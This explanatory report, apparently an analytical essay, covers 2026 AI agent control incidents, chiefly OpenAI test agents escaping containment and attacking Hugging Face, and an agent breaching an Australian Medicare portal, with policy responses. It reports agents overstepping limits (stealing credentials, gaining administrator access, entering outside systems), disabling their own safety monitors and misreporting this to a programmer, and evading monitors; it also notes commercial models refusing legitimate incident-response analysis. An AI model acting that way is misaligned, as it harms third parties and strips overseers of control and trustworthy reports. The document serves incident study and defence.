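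Both companies have stressed how fast the agents worked. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, the agents went from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so Hugging Face needed to react faster that weekend. But OpenAI mainly needed to act on what its employees had already seen. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the attack, and the on-call staff had investigated an alert two weeks before it.

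### The incident of 5 July and the restart

When the package server failed, OpenAI's responders found unauthorised accounts and other signs that someone had taken it over. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they removed a password that many test runs had shared, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. Then they brought a rebuilt server online, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

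OpenAI admits that what one team had seen in late May did not reach the leaders responsible for the 5 July incident. Those leaders did not know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication. The technical report shows that the staff who handled the June alert had also seen the board, so at least two groups inside OpenAI had information that the leaders needed and lacked.

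Without that information, the leaders saw a compromised server and repaired it competently. Rebuilding it also wiped the message board as a side effect. But the repair did not change the agents. Many of their tasks were still impossible, and the research model had been trained while the earlier board and internet access were available, in conditions that rewarded using them. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached an outside website again, and by that afternoon they had a new board.

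OpenAI had checked that the server was fit to restart, but it also needed evidence that the agents would stay within their limits. It could have gathered some by restarting with perhaps 50 agents while somebody read their network traffic. But a trial as short as an hour might have looked safe and still been misleading. OpenAI later found that the longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the board.

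### The weekend of the attack

Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July. They eventually reached 41 of its production machines, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several internal services. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then fixed the weaknesses that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

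It is less clear why the attack lost momentum. A large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, ended at the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person stopped them, and Hugging Face did not cut off the rest until the next day.

Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI models to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models they tried refused because the log was full of attack commands. The models' safety filters could not distinguish the victim of an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. It says that the analysis took hours instead of days, and recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need it.

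Wijk and colleagues had the same problem when they used an OpenAI model to read the agents' transcripts, but OpenAI lifted the filters for them. A victim without a contact at the model provider has no quick way to get the filters lifted at a weekend. Model providers could approve incident-response teams in advance, though an attacker who stole one of those accounts would also get past the filters.

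### Two investigations of one attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. The company had already gone to the police, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and possible victim, to find out whether the attackers had taken any OpenAI data.

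On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual use of credentials on the package server, and staff linked it to ExploitGym. They connected it with Hugging Face only on 20 July, when responders searched files that the agents had stored with an outside company and found Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

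So the warning came too late to protect those two credentials, and Hugging Face had not needed it. A company can revoke a stolen key without knowing who stole it, which is a good argument for doing so before the investigation is complete. The warning was still valuable because two companies that had worked separately now had the same keys, account and server address in their records. Companies could arrange to match their logs in this way, but OpenAI and Hugging Face got their match by luck, a week after the attack.

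Hugging Face's announcement contained no account names or server addresses that other companies could look for in their own logs. Publishing such details can warn an attacker or embarrass an innocent company whose equipment the attacker used, but a private channel between AI companies would avoid most of these problems. If Hugging Face had circulated the storage account's name on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched for it that day, discovered the intrusion sooner and perhaps stopped its tests before the agents took over the research cluster on 19 July. Those affected by a breach of a Medicare portal in Australia also received late notice.

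### Who contained what

At least five organisations owned something that the agents used or attacked, and each could contain only its own part.

| Organisation | Its part in the incident | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Target of the attack | Its own servers and credentials |
| OpenAI | Ran the agents, their models and the package server | The test runs, the models and its own network |
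| Storage company that OpenAI does not name | Hosted an account where agents kept files and stolen credentials | OpenAI began a process to preserve and remove the public files |
| Modal, a cloud host | A customer's application on its service became a relay for the agents | Modal confirmed that its underlying platform was secure |
| JFrog | Made the software on OpenAI's package server | Worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check fixes |

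Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from running. OpenAI was slow to do this, first trying to stop the test runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. During that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud storage service and gained control of the machine that hosted the package server. Some of these agents ran on a different research model. They had regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, so stopping one group of agents had not removed what another needed to continue.

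In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running at all. By 23 July it had reports that all work with that family of research models had stopped, but on 29 July, nine days after recognising its role in the intrusion, it found and shut down the last known version still in use, on computers it controlled.

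The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That goes further than OpenAI's account, in which the agents gained full control of one research cluster and reached many of its secrets but did not affect customer data or products. Russell also calls the event a loss of control, which is hard to dispute because OpenAI itself calls the incident a warning that such losses are now possible.

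### The RubyGems package flood of May 2026

In May 2026, a flood of packages hit RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software. OpenAI's technical report does not support attributing the flood to the company's agents, although they first reached the internet that month. The report describes agents using exposed credentials in late May to create storage and small applications on Hugging Face, in work unrelated to the July attack, but it does not mention a flood on RubyGems.

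According to the report, agents used a Ruby package on 13 July in an attack on OpenAI's own package server. This is not evidence of who sent the packages in May, because anyone can make a Ruby package.

OpenAI's silence does not clear its agents either, because the report covers only the Hugging Face incident and related events. A firm attribution would require a match like the one that connected the two companies' investigations in July, such as an account or server address that appears in both RubyGems' and OpenAI's records. A confirmed link would mean that the agents had affected the public much earlier than the July timeline suggests.

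### What the outside investigators could examine

Within days, OpenAI was under pressure to explain the intrusion. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided questions about the incident because the company was still investigating. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report, and on 29 July announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour.

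The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

| They could examine | They could not examine |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, nearly all from 7 July or later | The training runs in May and the attack on OpenAI's network after 13 July |
| A copy of the main message board | OpenAI's systems directly; they had to request data |
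| The impressions of nine OpenAI researchers | The quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, which they could also run themselves | The research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away |

These terms can be criticised for the control they gave OpenAI. The company set the dates, agreed the seven questions in advance, and could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It also limited that report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100.

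Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that some of their judgement calls in editing were influenced by the concern that a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. Their openness is to their credit, but it also shows the weakness of an investigation that depends on an invitation. Official air accident investigators don't have this worry, because the law lets them investigate whether or not the airline agrees.

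To OpenAI's credit, it let the investigators return twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300, which made the findings on scale much stronger. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, which was far too much for three people to read. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught several mistakes in this analysis but no deliberate deception, which they say they might not have noticed. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records of what the agents under investigation had done, although all those the investigators found were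 small tests. The totals of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore good estimates, but the accounts of what particular agents were trying to do deserve more caution.

The largest unanswered question about human control is why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. Three independent researchers have studied why the agents joined the attack, but they did not examine the staff's decision. OpenAI's technical report records the advice to continue without giving a reason for it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detects and responds to such incidents. The name and rank of the person who gave the advice matter less than what the on-call staff knew, whether they could have stopped the test on their own authority, and whether anyone would have blamed them for a false alarm.

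### Automatic alerts and training pauses

OpenAI's main change was to extend its monitoring of what agents write as they reason. It already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident occurred. By late August, it required this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It also required monitoring whenever its more capable Astra models used tools in ordinary work.

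The monitors now alert security staff and researchers, with a target of doing so within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the 27 June test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. This change is probably more important than the extra monitoring, because in June an alert had already reached the right people.

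If both steps take the full 30 minutes, agents can keep working for an hour. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face, which recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took over four and a half days. That averages about 160 an hour, and the busiest hours must have had many more. An hour's delay would have been short enough to prevent the July attack, which took days to prepare, but too long to prevent a single destructive command.

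OpenAI was also working on systems that would end a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert, and on tools to halt all tests or all agents of a particular type. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. In August these were still plans. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which might have helped on 7 July. OpenAI set these rules for itself, though lawmakers have since introduced bills that would let a government order a shutdown.

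Before publishing its report on 26 August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. By publication, some research had slowly resumed under the new controls, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A pause gives engineers time to repair the systems around a model but does not change the model itself, so OpenAI also began training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

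OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors, so it was testing them on behaviour it already knew about. It also found that the settings and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. That finding is of little use for predicting how agents will behave in a test where researchers have deliberately removed those protections.

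In October, two agents interfered with the new monitoring during coding work inside OpenAI, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 3 October, an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

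A further disclosure on 18 November concerned an OpenAI agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that this behaviour was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in what it reads.

These cases do not show whether such behaviour had become rarer by December 2026, because the number of disclosures depends on how hard OpenAI looks and how much it publishes. Better monitoring could make the record look worse for a while. In the October cases, the agents could edit the code that connected them to their monitors, a flaw that more monitoring of the same kind would not fix. OpenAI would need to run the monitors on systems its agents cannot change, and to treat a missing signal from a monitor as a reason to pause the agent.

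## US guidance on agents that act beyond their instructions

On 16 October 2026, ten days after an OpenAI agent removed its own monitor, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such events. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but said the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

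The agencies use "super intelligence" as a synonym for "artificial intelligence", so the term does not mean that the agents are more intelligent than people. A recent executive order directed the agencies to use the new term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Control incidents and near misses

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they may define the task or protect human oversight. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

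By these definitions, OpenAI had a control incident by 26 May, when its agents reached the internet through the package server. The notes that agents left on the server on 12 May were arguably a near miss. A company that investigated near misses would have had a reason to look at the message board while it still held only a few harmless notes.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The Hugging Face intrusion was both. An unauthorised payment by the French company's purchasing agent could be a control incident without any hacking. The agencies' other examples include operating physical machinery and contacting outsiders without permission.

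### When an attacker gives the instructions

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If the French company's agent sends €2,500 to a stranger because of a hidden instruction in a supplier's catalogue (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the payment as instructed. They also treat actions caused by a backdoor deliberately built into the model as instructed. National Law Review sums up the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

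The distinction is sensible because the two problems need different fixes. After a prompt injection, the company has to remove the hidden text, warn other buyers who use the catalogue and look for the attacker. If the agent sent the money on its own initiative, there is no text to remove, and every other agent running on the same model might do the same.

The person who receives the alert may know only that €2,500 has gone to an unknown account. Participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 said that ordinary monitoring may miss both prompt injections and unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Repeating the event may not reveal the cause either, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the hidden text works on 5% of attempts, an investigator who shows it to the agent 20 times has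 a 36% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

Badly configured tests are also hard to classify. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test that OpenAI ran with the evaluation company Irregular, in which a fictional target had the same name as a real website. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was not, and the model attacked the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI could argue that it had instructed the attack, but the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake.

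A company should therefore respond without waiting for a diagnosis, since in either case it needs to stop the agent, preserve the evidence and revoke any credentials the agent could have misused. The diagnosis matters later, because the agencies want companies to report control incidents to them voluntarily. A company that blames an unknown attacker too quickly would be withholding evidence about its own model.

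### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Minimal access, a list of permitted network addresses, drills, outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and securing the monitors | Bait that reveals an escaped agent, monitors that agents cannot alter |
| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown and repair | Saved model weights and logs, automatic shutdown, revoked credentials |
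| Recover | 7. Verified containment before agents resume | Clean rebuild, tests of every safeguard, a record of the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Timelines and transcripts for victims, voluntary reports of near misses |

Much of the preparation is ordinary good security, but the agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They recommend limiting communication between agents and using single-use infrastructure, which a company discards after each run. By contrast, thousands of agents shared OpenAI's package server and could find what others had left there. The agencies also say a company should start or resume a run only when its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

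For detection, the agencies name four layers to monitor: the model, the harness that turns its output into actions, the host machine and the network. They also warn that the text a monitor reads may contain an attack on the monitor. This is a danger when the monitor is a language model, because an agent could write something in its reasoning that persuades the monitor to ignore what follows.

### Stopping when a monitor fails

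The agencies want companies to have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or have been tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Companies should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents, even if those agents have done nothing wrong.

Stopping whenever a monitor fails can cause a lot of downtime. Suppose a fleet has one monitor at each of the four layers, and each monitor works 99.9% of the time. If the failures never overlap, the fleet is missing a monitor for about 40 minutes a week. If each failure lasts two minutes, the agents stop about 20 times a week, and if the checks before each restart take half an hour, the fleet is idle for about ten hours a week.

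Managers who lose ten hours a week will be tempted to switch off the rule. Adding a second monitor at each layer is a better remedy. If the two monitors fail independently, at least one layer would have no working monitor for only two or three seconds a week. A company could then let the agents continue when one monitor in a pair breaks down. It should still stop them at any sign of tampering, because an agent that has disabled one monitor may disable the other next.

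### Preserving the evidence

Single-use infrastructure makes it easy to destroy evidence, because cleaning up normally means deleting everything. To preserve it, a company can cut the network connection and revoke the credentials, then copy the machines before rebuilding them.

The agencies recommend keeping the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the test environment and the network logs, as far as investigators need them. They also recommend keeping records of actions that the system refused. If an agent tried 500 passwords before one worked, a log of only successful actions would show a single normal login.

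People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check the analysis. The METR and Redwood investigators fell short of the second recommendation when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack that the model had taken part in. The amount of material can also cause legal trouble, so National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these recommendations with their data-deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident.

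### Checks before agents resume

The company should first rebuild from versions it has verified, including the model's weights and the software around it, and fix or report the flaws the agents exploited. It should then confirm that each safeguard works:

- The monitors detect forbidden activity and alert someone.
- The logs record what the agents do, and the agents cannot change them.
- The network limits block every address that is not on the permitted list.
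- The stop mechanism stops the agents.
- The permission limits refuse actions outside the task.

OpenAI did only part of this before it resumed its tests on 7 July. Its engineers might have found the gap that agents found within a day if they had tried to reach a forbidden website from inside the test environment by the right route.

The agencies also suggest replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. This is a good minimum, but it tests only the route that the agents took last time. The agencies recommend having humans and other AI systems attack the controls as part of preparation, and doing the same to the new controls would be a harder test.

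If the incident happened during training, the model may have learned from it. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. For example, a company might penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it using a forbidden message board. The model could learn to stay off the board or to use it in ways the monitor misses. To tell which, the company would need a second monitor that wasn't used in the training.

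Finally, the company should document its decision to restart and the risk it has accepted. On 7 July, such a record would have helped only if the people signing it had known about the message board. Investigating similar agents for the same failure, as the agencies advise, might have alerted them to it.

### Guidance from the UK and five governments

In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance on cutting agents off from the infrastructure that runs their models. This works wherever the agents are running, so it helps when an operator has lost track of some of them, but it fails if they can use another model. The US practices address that danger by telling companies to pay particular attention to any channel through which agents could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

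Agencies in the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand produced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the NSA (2026) announced on 30 April. It predates the October practices, although National Law Review describes those as the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agentic AI.

The five governments wrote their guidance for organisations that adopt agents. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and not giving agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, according to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. In a passage quoted by the vendor newsletter TinyFish, they say that until methods for testing agents mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

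For the French company, this is probably more useful than the October practices. It could let its agents compare prices first, later let them order parts it can return, and have people handle any contracts it cannot cancel. This would limit the damage if nobody managed to stop an agent.

### Stand-down drills

The October practices include drills for control incidents but leave their design to each organisation. One proposal is a stand-down drill, which tests whether a whole team of agents loses access when told to stop. This drill has to be live, because a tabletop discussion can test whether staff know whom to call but not whether the agents lose access.

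The French company could run a stop drill on its fleet of 25 purchasing agents, five of them at a partner company. Beforehand, a tester should freeze one agent and schedule a harmless job to run after the stop, because a drill in which everything works normally would miss the most likely faults. An operator then gives the stop order without warning the engineers. The tester uses each agent's credentials to send a harmless request to every system the agent could reach, and repeats this every minute until all the requests fail.

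The result to record is the time until the last agent loses access, because an average can hide an agent that keeps access much longer than the rest. If 24 agents lose it in 10 seconds and one keeps it for 40 minutes, the average is under two minutes.

A company could run most drills on a copy of the fleet, where a half-finished purchase costs nothing, but it would need an occasional drill on the real fleet because the copy may not include the partner's systems. Drills are better at finding broken stop mechanisms than at proving that a mechanism will work, because even after 20 successful drills in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

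### Laboratories and victims

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that NIST's practices leave victims exposed. It counts roughly 30 incidents, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or tests. About half reached an outside party. The practices are mainly for those training or testing agents, which none of the victims was doing at the time.

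The charge is too harsh on notification, because the agencies tell AI companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own investigators. The agencies explicitly include organisations that were not the final target, which in July would have covered the Modal customer whose application the agents used as a relay.

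The complaint is much stronger on detection. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic could contact had not noticed anything. A reporting channel does not help victims who do not know they have something to report. AI companies can also be slow to notice. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days.

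TechRadar also objects that the four monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other companies' systems. This is a fair criticism of the monitoring advice, though the agencies do recommend limiting access and revoking the credentials that agents have obtained. Login records may be a victim's best evidence, because the victim owns them and the agent did not write them. Mitiga's co-founder has a commercial interest in companies buying more security, but the advice to keep these logs longer and out of agents' reach is sound.

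The practices are voluntary, so they give victims no right to be warned. But National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether an AI company acted reasonably, and a victim that received no warning could then cite the eighth practice in court.

### NIST's planned update

NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, already applies to victims as well as AI companies, and the agency plans to update it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. It lists future work that includes clarifying the respective responsibilities of the companies that develop, deploy and use models.

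According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It may also revise its guidance on logs. Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

Splitting the guidance into two parts would bring back the problem of the €2,500 payment, because a responder who cannot yet tell whether an attacker was involved would not know which part to use. NIST could avoid this by giving both parts the same first steps and asking responders to choose a part only after they have stopped the agents and saved the evidence.

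## The Medicare portal breach and notice between countries

In their published practices, the US agencies ask AI companies to notify everyone whose systems their agents have compromised. Three weeks before the practices came out, Australia's prime minister announced a case in which OpenAI had taken about a month to notify a foreign government.

### A question about skin medicines

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI wanted the model to answer from published statistics. The model had trouble finding the figure and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take", according to the company's statement, which is reprinted at length in IT-Online's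 *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). At about 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, uses this website to publish spending data. The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote at least one of its own to the server.

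Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said on 24 September that the agent had met repeated blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer" (*Press conference*, 2026). By then, neither the government nor OpenAI had found evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

OpenAI's agents also visited other Australian government sites. They obtained configuration data and operational logs from a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales. In Victoria, they used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear whether that information should have been accessible, because this depends on the Victorian agency's policies. This is a good reason to tell a system's owner early, since sometimes only the owner can say whether an agent broke in.

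### From the breach to the prime minister's office

The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister responsible for Services Australia tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The table combines Information Age's account of these messages with the prime minister's.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
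| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42 am | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, and the agency reports to the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
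| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

The prime minister's office heard about the breach after 92 days. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to write to the victim, and the remaining nine passed inside the Australian government. The agency could have handled those nine days better, but OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Analysts at a 24-hour security centre later helped to check the report, so someone could have started on it when the email arrived at 2.42 am.

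OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but they did not discuss the breach, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

The email's wording probably didn't help. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* quotes its opening, in which OpenAI reported "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". Someone sorting tip-offs could easily take this for an ordinary bug report, although OpenAI then explained that its model had already used the flaw.

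Despite the extra month, OpenAI's email was also wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of this, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left stolen passwords in use.

### What the October hearing established

On 6 October, a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. Kwon apologised, as the company had already done in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical contacts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

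Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. This means that for 29 days OpenAI knew about a vulnerability in a government server that the government did not know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it too.

OpenAI now says it will notify victims even when it does not fully understand what happened. As evidence of the change, Kwon cited its response to a further intrusion in New South Wales the week before the hearing, which it reported to the state government within 48 hours. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

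More notices may follow, because OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. Both Anthropic's finding and OpenAI's count come from the companies' searches of their own records.

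At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether anyone had committed an offence. It had set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department to review the incident and possible changes to the law.

### Late detection and late notice

A victim can hear late because the AI company has not noticed what its agent did, or because it has noticed and not told the victim. In the Hugging Face intrusion, nearly all the delay came from detection, since OpenAI warned Hugging Face on the day it recognised its own agents' role. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, longer than the Medicare breach. The police had the tip from the start, but they needed to know that a machine had made it up, because a tip can send officers to somebody's door within the hour.

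Detection requires monitoring, which is expensive and imperfect. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the Medicare activity and paged staff to review it urgently. Giving prompt notice costs very little, since it mostly requires a rule about who sends what to whom.

A legal deadline that runs from discovery would shorten only the second delay. Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by day 57 instead of day 83, which is better but still eight weeks after the breach. Such a deadline could also discourage companies from searching their old logs, because it never applies to an incident that nobody finds. Lawmakers could counter this by also requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

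### Which duties to report applied

Kwon described OpenAI's notices as "voluntary actions", and the existing laws largely bear him out.

| Law | Who has to report | Who receives the report | Did it cover the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Privacy Act | The organisation holding the personal information | The privacy regulator and the people affected | Probably not, because the agent does not seem to have reached personal information |
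| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the most capable models | A state emergency office, normally within 15 days | Probably not, because the law is about death, injury and catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Probably not, because the model was unreleased and the harm fell short of the Act's definition |
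| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The authority of the member state where the incident occurred | No, because it happened in Australia and the system was not a high-risk product on the EU market |

None of these laws requires an AI company to notify the owner of a system its agent has entered. Most breach laws put the duty to report on whoever holds the data, because they assume the intruder is a criminal who will not report anything. An AI company whose agent strays is an unusual intruder, because it has a full record of what happened and a reputation to protect. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome this. Lawmakers writing a duty for AI companies would have to decide whether it covers a test run in California that reaches a server in Canberra.

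### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 sets out the most detailed of these duties. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, a practice OpenAI says it learned from Australia. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering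 the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

The article will cover little until the Act's delayed rules on high-risk systems take effect. The European Commission published draft guidelines for the article in September 2025 and took comments until November. Critics objected that the draft assumed one system and one cause.

Their concern is easiest to see when every agent works as designed. For example, one company's agent might forecast that a hospital will need less of a medicine, another's might cut the order, and a third's might release the reserved stock to a different buyer, leaving patients without the medicine. Each provider could check its own logs, find no malfunction and conclude that someone else's system caused the shortage. Even if all three report, the authority may receive accounts of what look like three separate minor events, perhaps in three countries.

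The Act is more flexible than this criticism suggests, because it covers indirect harm and requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. The guidelines could therefore solve much of the problem without a change in the law. They could have each provider report when its agent took part in the chain of events, whether or not it was at fault, and include a shared incident number so that authorities can link the reports. They could not extend the article to near misses, because a serious incident requires actual harm.

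### The US–China incident channel

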